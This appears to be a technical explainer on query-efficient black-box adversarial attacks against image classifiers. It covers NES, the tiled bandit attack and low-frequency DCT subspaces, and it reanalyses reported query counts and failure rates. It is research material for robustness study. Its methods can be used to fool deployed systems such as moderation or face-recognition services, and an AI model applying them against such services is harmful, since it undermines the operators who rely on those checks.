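# Spatial smoothness and tiling in query-efficient black-box attacks on image classifiers

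## Estimating a gradient from queries, and what smoothness saves

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. With an image classifier the alteration, or perturbation, can be too faint for a person to notice. An attacker who holds the model itself has an easy job. They compute the input gradient, which is the vector of derivatives of the classifier's loss with respect to each pixel value, and shift the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss. (The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct answer.)

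A black-box attacker cannot do this, because they can only submit images to the classifier and read what comes back. Each submission, or query, takes time and often costs money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a commercial image-moderation service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400.

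A typical input has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, far too many to test one by one. The most query-efficient attacks change neighbouring pixels together, in tiles, blocks, squares, stripes or low-frequency waves. They rely on the smoothness prior, the assumption that nearby entries of the input gradient tend to be similar.

### What the attacker sees, and how papers score attacks

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the classifier's output scores for each query but not its weights or gradients. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Both situations occur in face recognition. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *QEBA* that face-recognition services usually return a confidence value to paying developers. A person logging in through an app built on such a service learns only whether the check succeeded.

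Early label-only attacks needed far more queries than attacks that used the classifier's scores. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, a standard classifier for the ImageNet photo collection, in which each image had to be classified as one randomly chosen wrong class. Untargeted attacks are easier because any wrong class will do. With the full scores, they succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, at a median of 11,650 queries. With labels alone, they succeeded on 90% of 100 images, at a median of 2.8 million queries. In place of a score, they submitted many noisy copies of each image and checked how the target class ranked across them.

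Later label-only attacks work at the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes. The attacker starts from an image that the classifier already places in the wrong class. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes how the attacker then repeatedly estimates the gradient, searches for a step size, and returns to the boundary by binary search. The binary search runs along the line towards the original image, so each round brings the adversarial image closer to the original.

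Every attack also works under a perturbation bound, a limit on the change to the image. The L-infinity bound limits how much any single value can change. A common choice is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels, and every value can change by that much regardless of the others. The L2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a larger change to some pixels leaves less for the rest. An L2 bound of 5, spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 input, would allow a change of less than 0.01 to each.

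Papers on score-based attacks usually report the mean or median number of queries and a failure rate, which is the share of images that the attacker could not get misclassified within the bound and a cap on queries. The mean and median generally cover only successful attacks, which can make a stronger attack look slower. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) compares NES, which the next pages explain, with a method that carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next. On Inception-v3, under an L-infinity bound and a cap of 10,000 queries, NES averages 1,735 queries and fails on 22.2% of the images, while the carry-over method averages 1,781 and fails on only 11.6%. On the images that NES solved, the carry-over method averages 1,214 queries. If it solved all of those, it averaged around 5,900 queries on the additional tenth of the images, and these hard cases pull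 its overall mean above that of NES.

The comparison also depends on whether it uses the mean or the median. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) reports that NES took a mean of 1,427 queries and a median of 800 against Inception-v3, while a tile-based successor took a mean of 887 and a median of 222. The successor reduces the mean by a factor of 1.6 but the median by a factor of 3.6, because a minority of hard-to-attack images dominates the mean. Ratios that combine numbers from different papers deserve some caution for the same reasons.

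Label-only attacks that begin from a misclassified image never fail in this sense, so papers report how close to the original image the attacker gets with a given number of queries, or how often the attacker gets within a chosen distance.

### Finite differences and NES

Suppose the attacker sees scores, and can therefore compute the loss L of any image they submit. The obvious way to recover the gradient at an image x is the method of finite differences. Raise one pixel value by a small amount δ, query the result, subtract the loss of the unaltered image and divide by δ:

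∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + δeᵢ) − L(x)) / δ

Here eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Each pixel value takes one query, and the unaltered image takes one more. Inception-v3 accepts images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colour channels, which makes d = 268,203 values, so estimating a single gradient takes 268,204 queries. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives a more accurate, two-sided version, which compares x + δeᵢ with x − δeᵢ and takes two queries per value. The gradient changes as the image changes, so an attacker who wants several steps needs to estimate it again for each one.

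An attack can succeed with a poor estimate, however. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave a random 20% of the coordinates the correct sign of the gradient and set the other signs at random. Half of the random signs were correct by chance, so about three in five signs were correct overall. A single step of 0.05 in every coordinate, using these signs, fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

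Natural evolution strategies (NES) can roughly estimate a gradient with few queries. Ilyas and colleagues introduced its score-based form for black-box attacks.

1. Draw a random direction u, with an independent Gaussian random number for each pixel value.
2. Query the classifier at x + σu and at x − σu, where σ is small (0.001 in their experiments).
3. Multiply u by the difference between the two scores. A direction along which the score rises steeply gets a large positive weight, and one along which it falls gets a negative weight.
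4. Repeat for a batch of directions, add up the weighted directions and divide by 2σ times their number. The result is the gradient estimate.
5. Move every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the estimate, clip the image back to within the perturbation bound, and start again from the new image.

Each batch contained 50 queries, covering 25 directions and their opposites, so the median targeted attack with full scores ran for about 233 steps.

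NES uses fewer queries than finite differences because it stops early. A query along a random direction is no more informative than a query about one pixel, because each finite difference yields one inner product of the gradient with a known vector. Random directions do have a practical advantage, since they give an estimate for every pixel and an L-infinity bound lets the attacker change every pixel by as much as it could change one. After k measurements, the attacker has k linear equations in the gradient's d unknown components. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues prove that when k is far below d, NES comes very close to the least-squares solution of these equations. They also prove that least squares is the minimum-error estimator when nothing is known about the gradient. An attacker therefore needs some prior knowledge of the gradient to do much better than NES.

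### Spatial frequency and cosine waves

Smoothness is knowledge of this kind, and it is usually measured by spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern alternates across an image, in cycles per pixel. A row of pixels with the same brightness has a frequency of 0. If the pixels alternate between light and dark, a full cycle takes two pixels and the frequency is 0.5, the highest possible on a pixel grid. Light and dark stripes that are each six pixels wide repeat every twelve pixels, so their frequency is about 0.08.

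The discrete cosine transform (DCT) is a way of writing an image as a sum of cosine waves, ordered from low to high spatial frequency. For a row of N pixels, wave number j takes the value cos((i + ½)jπ/N) at pixel i, where both counts start from 0. It completes j half-cycles across the row, so its frequency is j/(2N). A row of four pixels has four waves:

| Wave | Values at the four pixels | Cycles per pixel | Appearance |
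|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | uniform |
| 1 | 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92 | 0.125 | fades from light to dark |
| 2 | 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71 | 0.25 | light ends, dark middle |
| 3 | 0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38 | 0.375 | alternates at every pixel |

Any row of four pixels can be written as a mixture of these waves in exactly one way. For a two-dimensional image, each pattern is a horizontal wave multiplied by a vertical wave. Two slow waves give broad, soft patches of light and dark, while the two fastest give nearly a checkerboard.

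The waves are perpendicular, and Li and colleagues' scaling factors give each one length 1. The squared length of an image therefore equals the sum of its squared wave weights, so we can calculate what fraction of a gradient's squared length comes from slow waves. Keeping only the slowest quarter of the waves in each direction leaves one sixteenth of the weights, or 9,408 out of 150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

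Tiles give a different kind of smoothness. A tile is a square of pixels on a fixed grid that all receive the same change within a colour channel. A tiled perturbation is therefore weighted towards low frequencies, but the sharp jumps at tile borders also contain high frequencies.

### The arithmetic of a search subspace

Slow waves and tiles both define a search subspace, a restricted set of perturbations whose dimension m is smaller than the number d of image values. To see what this restriction saves, we can measure the quality of a gradient estimate by the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient g. If the attacker moves the image a short distance η along the estimate, and the loss is close to linear over that distance, the loss rises by η times the length of g times this cosine. The rise is therefore largest when the cosine is 1, and there is none when the cosine is 0.

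The squared cosine is more convenient than the cosine because it grows in proportion to the number of queries. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) supports its use by showing that, for smooth convex problems, the guaranteed speed of convergence rises with the squared cosine. It also shows that the best estimate of g from a given set of queried directions is the projection of g onto the space they span.

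Scale g to length 1, and pick d mutually perpendicular directions at random. The squared components of g along these directions add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each squared component is 1/d on average. An attacker who queries k of the directions learns k of the components. The expected squared cosine of their estimate is therefore

k/d.

For the 25 directions of one NES batch on Inception-v3, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.00009. The cosine is therefore roughly 0.01, and the angle is more than 89 degrees. NES still works because it takes hundreds of such steps and because Ilyas and colleagues add momentum, which blends the estimates from successive steps.

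Now let the attacker query only directions inside an m-dimensional subspace. The gradient splits into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The captured share α is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies inside. Queries within the subspace reveal nothing about the perpendicular part. The inside part occupies m dimensions, so k random perpendicular directions pick up k/m of it on average, and the expected squared cosine becomes

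α k/m, for k up to m.

At k = m the attacker knows the part of the gradient inside the subspace exactly, and the squared cosine is α. Further queries in the subspace cannot improve it. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) finds the same limit for label-only attacks. When the score function and the mapping into image space are both linear, the best possible cosine is the length of the projected gradient divided by the length of the full gradient, which is √α.

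An attacker who averages random directions, as in NES, does slightly worse than this because the directions overlap. Cheng and colleagues prove an error formula for averaged estimates. Applying it to unit directions drawn uniformly from the subspace gives an effective squared cosine of αk/(m + k − 1). This is about αk/m when k is well below m. At k = m it is only about α/2, and it approaches α slowly as k grows further.

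The saving in queries follows by division. To reach a squared cosine of c, the attacker needs about cd directions in the full space and cm/α in the subspace. The subspace is cheaper by a factor of about

α d/m,

provided that c lies well below α.

This result changes surprisingly little when the attacker sees only labels instead of scores. Li and colleagues consider an attacker whose current image lies exactly on the decision boundary, who makes very small probes and learns only on which side each probe lands. They prove that the expected cosine, in the notation used here, is a constant times √(αk/m). The constant lies between 2/π and 1 and settles near 0.8 in high dimensions. It is practically the same for the full space and for a large subspace, so it cancels and the saving is again αd/m. The squared cosine is about a third lower than with scores, so a label at the boundary is worth around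 two thirds of a score. The label-only attacker also needs extra queries for the binary searches.

Li and colleagues also give a numerical example with 150,528 image values and 100 queries, for which their formula yields a cosine of about 0.02 in the full space. They report that a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions captured half of the gradient's length, so α is 25% and the saving is fourfold. They put the resulting cosine at around 0.06, which looks too high. A fourfold saving implies a doubled cosine, and their own formula gives about 0.04. Even with the constant at its maximum of 1, the cosine stays below 0.052.

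### When a subspace pays

Searching fewer dimensions does not in itself save queries. A subspace chosen at random captures about m/d of the gradient's squared length, because it is chosen independently of the gradient. With α = m/d the saving is a factor of exactly 1, so the attacker saves no queries. There are fewer dimensions to explore, but they contain proportionately less of the gradient. Restricting the search to the subspace also limits how accurate the estimate can become.

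In an experiment that fits this, Yan and colleagues attacked a classifier of small CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values each) within random subspaces of various dimensions, using 1,000 images and a cap of 2,000 queries. Above 500 dimensions the failure rate, the mean and the median barely changed, and at 2,000 dimensions the failure rate of about 10% was comparable to that of the same attack in the full space. They take this as a sign that the problem may have a lower intrinsic dimension than expected. The formula allows a simpler explanation. In a random subspace the expected squared cosine is k/d for any m, so the curve should be flat even for a gradient with no structure, until m is so small that the ceiling of m/d limits the result. At 500 dimensions that ceiling is about 16%. Yan and colleagues themselves conclude that random bases help only to a limited extent.

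A smooth subspace saves queries if, and only if, real gradients are smoother than chance, meaning that α exceeds m/d. This can hold even if most of the gradient lies outside the subspace. For Inception-v3 with tiles six pixels wide, fifty tiles cover each side of the image (the last one is a pixel short), and three colour channels make m = 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500, against d = 268,203. The threshold m/d is therefore 2.8%. If the tiles captured 25% of the gradient's squared length, the saving would be 0.25 × 268,203 / 7,500, or about ninefold. To reach a squared cosine of 1%, the attacker would need about 300 directions, compared with about 2,680 in the full space. The 25% is illustrative, not a measurement for tiles of this size. *Prior Convictions* measures how closely tiled gradients resemble true ones, and other studies have measured the frequency content of gradients directly.

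In this example α is 25%, so three quarters of the squared gradient lie outside the subspace and the cosine can be at most 0.5. Under an L2 bound, even the best perturbation inside the subspace raises a linear loss only half as much as the best unrestricted perturbation of the same length. This may not matter if the bound is generous. But when the bound is tight, a subspace that reduces the number of queries could also leave more images unsolved, which is another reason to read query counts and failure rates together.

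The best subspace dimension depends on how many queries the attacker uses for each estimate. Zhang and colleagues point out that a smaller subspace is quicker to explore but retains less of the gradient, so an intermediate size is best. In an invented example, six-pixel tiles capture 25% of the gradient's squared norm, and twelve-pixel tiles, which have only 1,875 dimensions, capture 10%. With 100 averaged directions per estimate, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.33% for the small tiles and 0.51% for the large ones. With 5,000 directions, it is 10% for the small tiles and 7% for the large ones, which are nearing their limit of 10%. An attacker who takes many steps from rough estimates should therefore use a coarser grid than one who takes a few steps from more accurate estimates.

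### What the formula assumes

The loss must be close to linear over the length of a probe. For the label-only case, Li and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected cosine that falls as the score function's curvature and the probe size grow relative to the gradient. The comparison also depends on k being well below m, as the large-tile case above shows. Under an L-infinity bound, the best step follows the sign of the gradient, so the squared cosine is only a proxy for progress.

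Real attacks most freely break the assumption that the attacker chooses every direction without regard to earlier replies. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues found that the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack typically have a cosine of about 0.9 with each other, so an attacker who reuses old estimates gains an advantage that αd/m does not include. Random search departs further from the assumptions behind αd/m. The attacker proposes a random change and keeps it only if the loss improves, without estimating any gradient, and the change can be far too large for a linear approximation to hold. In *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), each proposal under the L-infinity bound pushes a whole square of pixels to the limit of that bound. If such an attack saves more queries than αd/m allows, the captured share cannot fully explain the saving.

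## Tiled gradient estimates in the bandit attack

NES estimates the gradient for each pixel value separately from its neighbours and starts afresh with each batch of queries. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues introduce a bandit attack that keeps one running gradient estimate throughout. In the full version, this estimate has one number per tile and colour channel. They ran the attack with and without tiles, so their results show fairly directly what tiling adds.

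### What least squares assumes

Put the k queried directions into the rows of a matrix A, so that the measured slopes are y = Ag for the unknown gradient g. Of the many gradients that fit these slopes, least squares picks the shortest, which is

Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y,

while NES returns Aᵀy, up to a scale factor. The extra factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions. Two random directions in 268,203 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002, so there is hardly any overlap to correct.

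The bound that Ilyas and colleagues prove is much weaker than this argument. It limits how far the inner product with g for least squares can exceed that for NES. With 300,000 image values and 100 queries, the limit is 5/4 of the gradient's squared length. The least-squares inner product can never exceed the squared length and averages about 1/3,000 of it, so the bound is uninformative at this size. The conclusion still holds because, by the error formula of Cheng and colleagues, averaging 100 random directions instead of solving the equations lowers the squared cosine by only about 0.03%.

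No unbiased estimator has lower variance than least squares when there are as many queries as dimensions and the noise is Gaussian. When there are far fewer queries, the shortest least-squares solution has the lowest variance among the estimators that fit the measurements exactly. Neither result covers an attacker who knows that some gradients are more likely than others.

Suppose an image has two pixels whose gradient entries have the same typical size and a correlation of 0.8. The attacker queries the left pixel and finds a slope of 1. Least squares gives the estimate (1, 0), the shortest vector consistent with that slope. An attacker who knows the correlation would guess (1, 0.8), and could have queried the direction that raises both pixels together instead. On average, that direction contains 90% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 50% for either pixel alone. Querying it therefore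 captures 1.8 times as much of the squared length, which is the saving αd/m for α = 0.9, d = 2 and m = 1.

### The time prior

The gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.9, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the measurement with larger steps, up to an L2 length of 4.0, which is a typical bound for a whole perturbation. Successive gradients were still clearly correlated.

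The attacker has only a poor estimate of the previous gradient, so this does not give them a cosine of 0.9, but it does let them add estimates up. If the gradient stayed fixed, reaching a cosine of 0.1 on Inception-v3 would take about 2,680 random directions, or about 107 NES batches of 25 directions each. An attacker might reach that cosine by keeping a running total of the estimates, but not by discarding each batch's estimate.

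### Tiles as a projection

For the second prior, Ilyas and colleagues took the true gradients of 5,000 random ImageNet images and averaged each one over square tiles, separately in each colour channel. They then enlarged the result to the original size by giving every pixel in a tile the tile's mean, and computed its cosine similarity with the original gradient. They describe the similarity as relatively high even for large tiles.

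This cosine is the square root of the captured share. Averaging and enlarging is an orthogonal projection onto the tiled perturbations, because the part that it removes sums to zero within every tile and is therefore perpendicular to anything constant on the tiles. The inner product of g with its tiled version Pg then equals the squared length of Pg, and dividing by both lengths gives

cosine = |Pg| / |g| = √α.

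For example, suppose the gradient within a tile of 2 × 2 pixels is 3, 1, 2, 2. Its squared length is 18. The mean is 2, so the tiled version has a squared length of 16. The captured share is therefore 89% and the cosine is 0.94. If the entries are 3, −1, −2, 2, the squared length is still 18 but the mean is only 0.5. The captured share drops to 6% and the cosine to 0.24.

A high cosine means more for large tiles than for small ones. Tiles with sides of s pixels reduce the number of dimensions by a factor of s², so a gradient with no spatial structure would have a cosine of about 1/s with its tiled version. The predicted saving αd/m becomes

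(s × cosine)².

With six-pixel tiles, a cosine of 0.17 saves nothing, 0.33 saves a factor of four and 0.5 saves a factor of nine. (Squaring an average cosine slightly understates the average captured share, because the cosine varies between images.)

Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether gradients are sparse, meaning that a few large components hold most of the squared length. Compressive sensing, a family of signal-processing methods, can recover a sparse vector from few measurements without knowing in advance which components are large. The researchers expressed 5,000 Inception-v3 gradients in three bases: single pixel values, wavelets (localised waves of various sizes) and principal components. The gradients were not significantly sparse in any of the three, although they might be in another basis.

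Smoothness can save queries even without sparsity, as in the earlier example, where tiles gave a ninefold saving despite missing three quarters of the squared gradient. But the sparsity result does make it unlikely that tiles capture a very large share. The coarser wavelets cover roughly the same smooth patterns as tiles, so if tiles captured 90% of the squared gradient, the gradients would have looked sparse in the wavelet basis.

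### The algorithm

The attack takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the loss from that action. Here the action is a gradient estimate, and the loss is the negative of its inner product with the true gradient. The attacker stores the estimate in a latent vector v, which starts at zero and has 7,500 entries for Inception-v3 with six-pixel tiles. Each round has five steps.

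1. Draw a random direction u on the same grid of tiles, with Gaussian entries scaled so that its length is about 1.
2. Form v + δu and v − δu, where δ sets how far the attack explores around the current estimate. Enlarge both to the size of the image by giving every pixel its tile's value.
3. Query the current image twice, moved a short way along each of these vectors.
4. Subtract the second loss from the first, scale the difference, multiply it by u and add the product to v. If moving towards u raised the loss more, v shifts towards u.
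5. Enlarge the new v and move the image along it. Under an L2 bound, the step has a fixed length in the direction of v. Under an L-infinity bound, every pixel value moves by a fixed amount according to the sign of v. Bring the image back within the bound and start the next round.

Step 4 of the pseudocode in *Prior Convictions* has the opposite sign, which would turn v away from the gradient. This looks like a notation error.

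When the loss is linear over the length of a probe, v contributes equally to both queries and cancels, so their difference depends only on the slope along u. The vector v is then the sum of all random directions so far, each weighted by its slope, and the attack is NES with a batch of one direction and a running sum that never resets. For the L-infinity bound, Ilyas and colleagues use a multiplicative update that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. This amounts to passing the same sum through an S-shaped function, which leaves the signs unchanged, and the image step uses only the signs.

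The L-infinity step is 0.01 and the bound is 0.05, so a pixel value whose update keeps the same sign reaches the bound after five rounds, or ten queries. By then v contains only five random directions and is almost entirely noise. For most of the attack, the image is therefore at or near the edge of the allowed region, and progress comes from reversing wrong signs.

Later papers give a "tile size" of 50 for this attack, while *Prior Convictions* gives six pixels. The two agree if 50 is the number of tiles along each side of the image, since 299/50 is about 6. Andriushchenko and colleagues list a tile size of 28 for the bandit attack on handwritten digits (MNIST) of 28 × 28 pixels. A tile 28 pixels wide would cover the whole digit and leave the attack a single number to adjust. If 28 is instead the number of tiles per side, each tile is one pixel. They chose the value by grid search for L2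 attacks on a network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, so the best setting in that case was apparently no tiling.

### How much the tiles saved

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 10,000 random ImageNet images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. They compared NES, the bandit attack with memory alone, and the bandit attack with memory and tiles. The last column gives the mean over only the images that NES also solved.

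| Bound | Attack | Mean queries | Failure rate | Mean on images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| L-infinity | memory | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| L-infinity | memory and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| L2 | NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| L2 | memory | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| L2 | memory and tiles | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

On the images that NES solved, memory reduces the mean number of queries by a factor of 1.4 under L-infinity and 1.2 under L2. Adding tiles reduces it by further factors of 1.7 and 2.4. The combined factors are 2.5 and 2.9, although *Prior Convictions* claims a factor of 5 for L2 in its text. Adding tiles also cuts the failure rate by more than half under L-infinity and by about half under L2. Memory accounts for most of the total drop in failures under L-infinity, while tiles account for about four fifths of the drop under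 L2.

These factors describe the effect of adding tiles to an attack that already has memory. Tiles might save more or fewer queries when added to plain NES. Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry's code repository for the attack, *blackbox bandits*, has separate switches for NES and tiling, but their results include no run of NES with tiles.

The gain from memory is small given how similar successive gradients are, probably because NES already has a form of memory in the perturbed image, which is the sum of all earlier steps. In the L2 runs, NES takes steps of length 0.3, each based on ten queries. Successive estimates are almost perpendicular, so the perturbation needs about 178 steps, or 1,780 queries, to reach a length of 4. Until the perturbation reaches its bound, it keeps all the information from earlier estimates. Under L-infinity, the attack loses more information because each step keeps only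 the signs and the bound cuts off values that have moved too far, which fits the larger gain from memory there.

Results from a later paper also suggest that extra memory adds little to NES. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) tested NES with momentum settings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in targeted attacks on Inception-v3. The mean number of queries stayed between 16,284 and 16,977. The paper did not report a run without momentum.

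### Comparison with the linear prediction

For six-pixel tiles, d/m is about 36, so the predicted saving, αd/m, is about 36 times the captured share α. To match the observed factors of 1.7 and 2.4, α would have to be about 5% under L-infinity and 7% under L2. The corresponding cosines are 0.22 and 0.26, not far above the 0.17 expected by chance, and it would be odd to call them relatively high. The true captured share is therefore probably larger, and the tiles probably saved less than the formula predicts.

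The ceiling on accuracy inside the subspace does not explain the shortfall. With memory alone, the attack used about 600 directions per image under L-infinity, which would give a squared cosine of about 0.2% if the gradient were fixed. With a captured share of 25%, the tiled attack would need fewer than 70 directions to reach the same squared cosine, which is far below the ceiling, but in practice it used about 350.

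The settings may explain part of the shortfall. Ilyas and colleagues list the same step sizes and learning rates for both versions of the bandit attack, even though one version estimates 268,203 numbers and the other 7,500. Tuning the settings separately for each version could change the ratio in either direction. A few difficult images can also strongly affect the means, and a linear approximation may work least well on those images.

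The last column of the table may also understate the saving, as the results for VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, suggest. Under L2, the tiled attack has a mean of 594 queries over all the images that it solved, but 1,219 over the images that NES solved, which should be the easier ones. The higher mean makes sense if it counts failures as 10,000 queries. The tiled attack failed on 17.2% of the images and NES on 11.6%, so the tiled attack must have failed on at least 6% of the images that NES solved. Counted at 10,000 queries each, these failures alone would add about 630 queries to the mean, and the remaining images would average about 625, close to the 594. If the same rule applies to Inception-v3, the tiled attack's mean of 999 under L2 also includes some failures, and its typical saving on solved images could be larger than 2.4.

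### Other classifiers and the corrected runs

On VGG16 under L2, the full bandit attack failed more often than NES. On ResNet-50 under L2, their failure rates were almost the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the settings on Inception-v3 and used them unchanged on the other networks, which could have hurt the bandit attack.

Andriushchenko and colleagues later found a bug in the bandit code that also affects these numbers. Classifiers usually receive standardised images, with the average brightness subtracted and the contrast rescaled. The code skipped this step when it selected the images that the classifier got right, so the attack ran only on images that the network classified correctly without standardisation, even though the network was trained on standardised images. These may well be unusually clear images that are harder to attack, which would explain why fixing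 the bug improved the results. Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed it and repeated the full bandit attack on 1,000 images.

| Bound | Classifier | NES failures, original | Bandit failures, original | Bandit failures, corrected | Bandit mean queries, original | Bandit mean queries, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Inception-v3 | 22.2% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 1,117 | 957 |
| L-infinity | ResNet-50 | 10.4% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 722 | 727 |
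| L-infinity | VGG16 | 10.5% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 370 | 394 |
| L2 | Inception-v3 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 9.8% | 1,858 | 1,486 |
| L2 | ResNet-50 | 10.1% | 9.7% | 6.8% | 993 | 939 |
| L2 | VGG16 | 11.6% | 17.2% | 10.2% | 594 | 511 |

The failure rate falls in all six cases, most sharply for VGG16. In the corrected runs, the bandit attack fails on 10.2% of the images for VGG16 under L2, slightly below the original 11.6% for NES. But Andriushchenko and colleagues did not rerun NES, which might also improve. Nor did they rerun the bandit attack with memory alone, so the estimates of what tiles add are still based on the original selection of images. Later comparisons with the bandit attack should use the corrected numbers.

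Moon and colleagues repeated NES and the full bandit attack on a separate copy of Inception-v3, using settings obtained from the bandit attack's creators. Under an L-infinity bound of 0.05, NES failed on 19.7% of 10,000 images and the bandit attack on 5.1%. The bandit attack also reduced the mean from 1,660 to 1,030 queries and the median from 900 to 286. On the images that NES attacked successfully, the bandit attack was 2.8 times faster, close to the original factor of 2.5.

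Moon and colleagues also tightened the bound, which tests whether restricting perturbations to tiles leaves more images unsolved. They retuned most of the settings for each bound but kept the six-pixel tiles. At a bound of 0.01, the bandit attack succeeded on 72.4% of the images and NES on 48.2%, a wider gap than at 0.05. The bandit attack was also 3.4 times faster on the images that NES solved. Within 10,000 queries, finding a good direction seems to matter more than the restriction to tiles.

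The result reversed for targeted attacks, where NES did better than the bandit attack. With a cap of 100,000 queries, Moon and colleagues found that NES succeeded on 99.7% of 1,000 images with a median of 12,650 queries, while the bandit attack succeeded on 92.3% with a median of 18,642. They tuned two of the bandit attack's learning rates for this task but left the tile size and other settings unchanged, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

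Restricting the search to a subspace could also contribute to the bandit attack's poor result, because the advantage of a subspace shrinks as queries accumulate. In 12,650 queries, NES measures 6,325 directions. If the gradient stayed fixed and the attack kept everything it learned, the squared cosine would be about 2.3% in the full space and about 0.46α with six-pixel tiles. These are equal when α is 5%. If α is 5% to 7%, as inferred from the untargeted runs, tiles would save few or no queries in such a long attack. If α is 25%, the squared cosine would still be about five times higher with tiles, and the poor result would need another explanation, such as the bandit attack's settings.

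## Low-frequency cosine bases, with scores and with labels only

Building a perturbation from only the lowest-frequency waves of the discrete cosine transform sets a firm limit on its spatial frequency. Tiles also make a perturbation smooth, but they don't set such a limit. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) applied this restriction to NES, which uses scores, and to the boundary attack, which uses only labels. Both attacks kept their basic search procedure but drew their random noise from the smaller, low-frequency space.

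### Sampling low-frequency noise

For an image of N × N pixels, the attacker makes the noise as follows, separately in each colour channel.

1. Set up a grid of N × N wave weights, with the slowest waves in the top left corner.
2. Fill the top left square of rN × rN weights with independent Gaussian random numbers, and leave the rest at zero.
3. Apply the inverse DCT, which adds up the waves with these weights and returns an image of smooth noise.

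The ratio r applies to each side of the grid, so the share of waves kept is r². With r = 1/8 and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the attacker keeps 28 × 28 waves per channel, or 2,352 of 150,528 across all channels. The highest-frequency wave kept repeats about every 17 pixels. Because the waves are perpendicular and have length 1, the noise is equally likely to point in any direction within the subspace.

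Guo and colleagues first tested the noise without any search. They added random perturbations of a fixed L2 length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Unrestricted noise (r = 1) succeeded least often, and noise with r around 1/8 succeeded most often. For a linear loss, a random direction in the subspace has an average squared cosine of α/m with the gradient, so noise should work best where α/m is largest. If the gradient's power fell steadily with frequency, the smallest subspace would work best. The peak at 1/8 suggests that the slowest waves, such as a uniform change of brightness, affect the classifier less than slightly faster ones. However, the perturbations were large, so the linear model is only a rough guide.

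In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues measured how much the restriction increases the size of the perturbation. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack inside each subspace. This is a white-box method that uses gradient descent to find a small perturbation. The last column gives their mean squared changes, converted to L2 lengths.

| Ratio r | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared change | Equivalent L2 length |
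|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 | 2.0 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 | 3.2 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 4.9 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56% | 0.000156 | 4.8 |

For a linear loss, the squared length of the shortest successful perturbation inside a subspace is 1/α times that of the shortest unrestricted one. At r = 1/8 the squared length rose by a factor of 2.5, which would imply a captured share α of 40%. This is probably too high for the gradient at any one image, because Li and colleagues measured only 25% in a subspace with four times as many dimensions, and an optimiser can move to points where the loss changes steeply along low-frequency directions. But even a captured share of 10% would make αd/m more than 6, and the two black-box attacks saved less than that.

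### NES and the boundary attack on slow waves

The NES experiment used targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an L-infinity bound of 0.03 and a cap of 100,000 queries. With r = 1/2, which keeps a quarter of the waves, the median query count fell from 22,389 to 12,444 and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. Searching a quarter of the dimensions can reduce queries by at most a factor of 4, even if those dimensions contain the whole gradient. The observed factor of 1.8 corresponds to capturing 45% of the gradient.

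Guo and colleagues found that the choice of r made little difference to NES, although a smaller subspace could in principle save many more queries. The length of the attack may explain this. In 12,444 queries, NES measures about 6,200 directions, more than twice the number of dimensions at r = 1/8, so an attack in that subspace would be close to the best result it can reach.

They describe the resulting NES perturbation as low-frequency too, but this is only partly true if each step still follows the sign of the estimate, as in ordinary NES. Taking the sign of a smooth pattern produces flat patches with sharp borders, which contain high frequencies. In that case, the restriction to low frequencies applies to the gradient estimate but not strictly to the perturbation.

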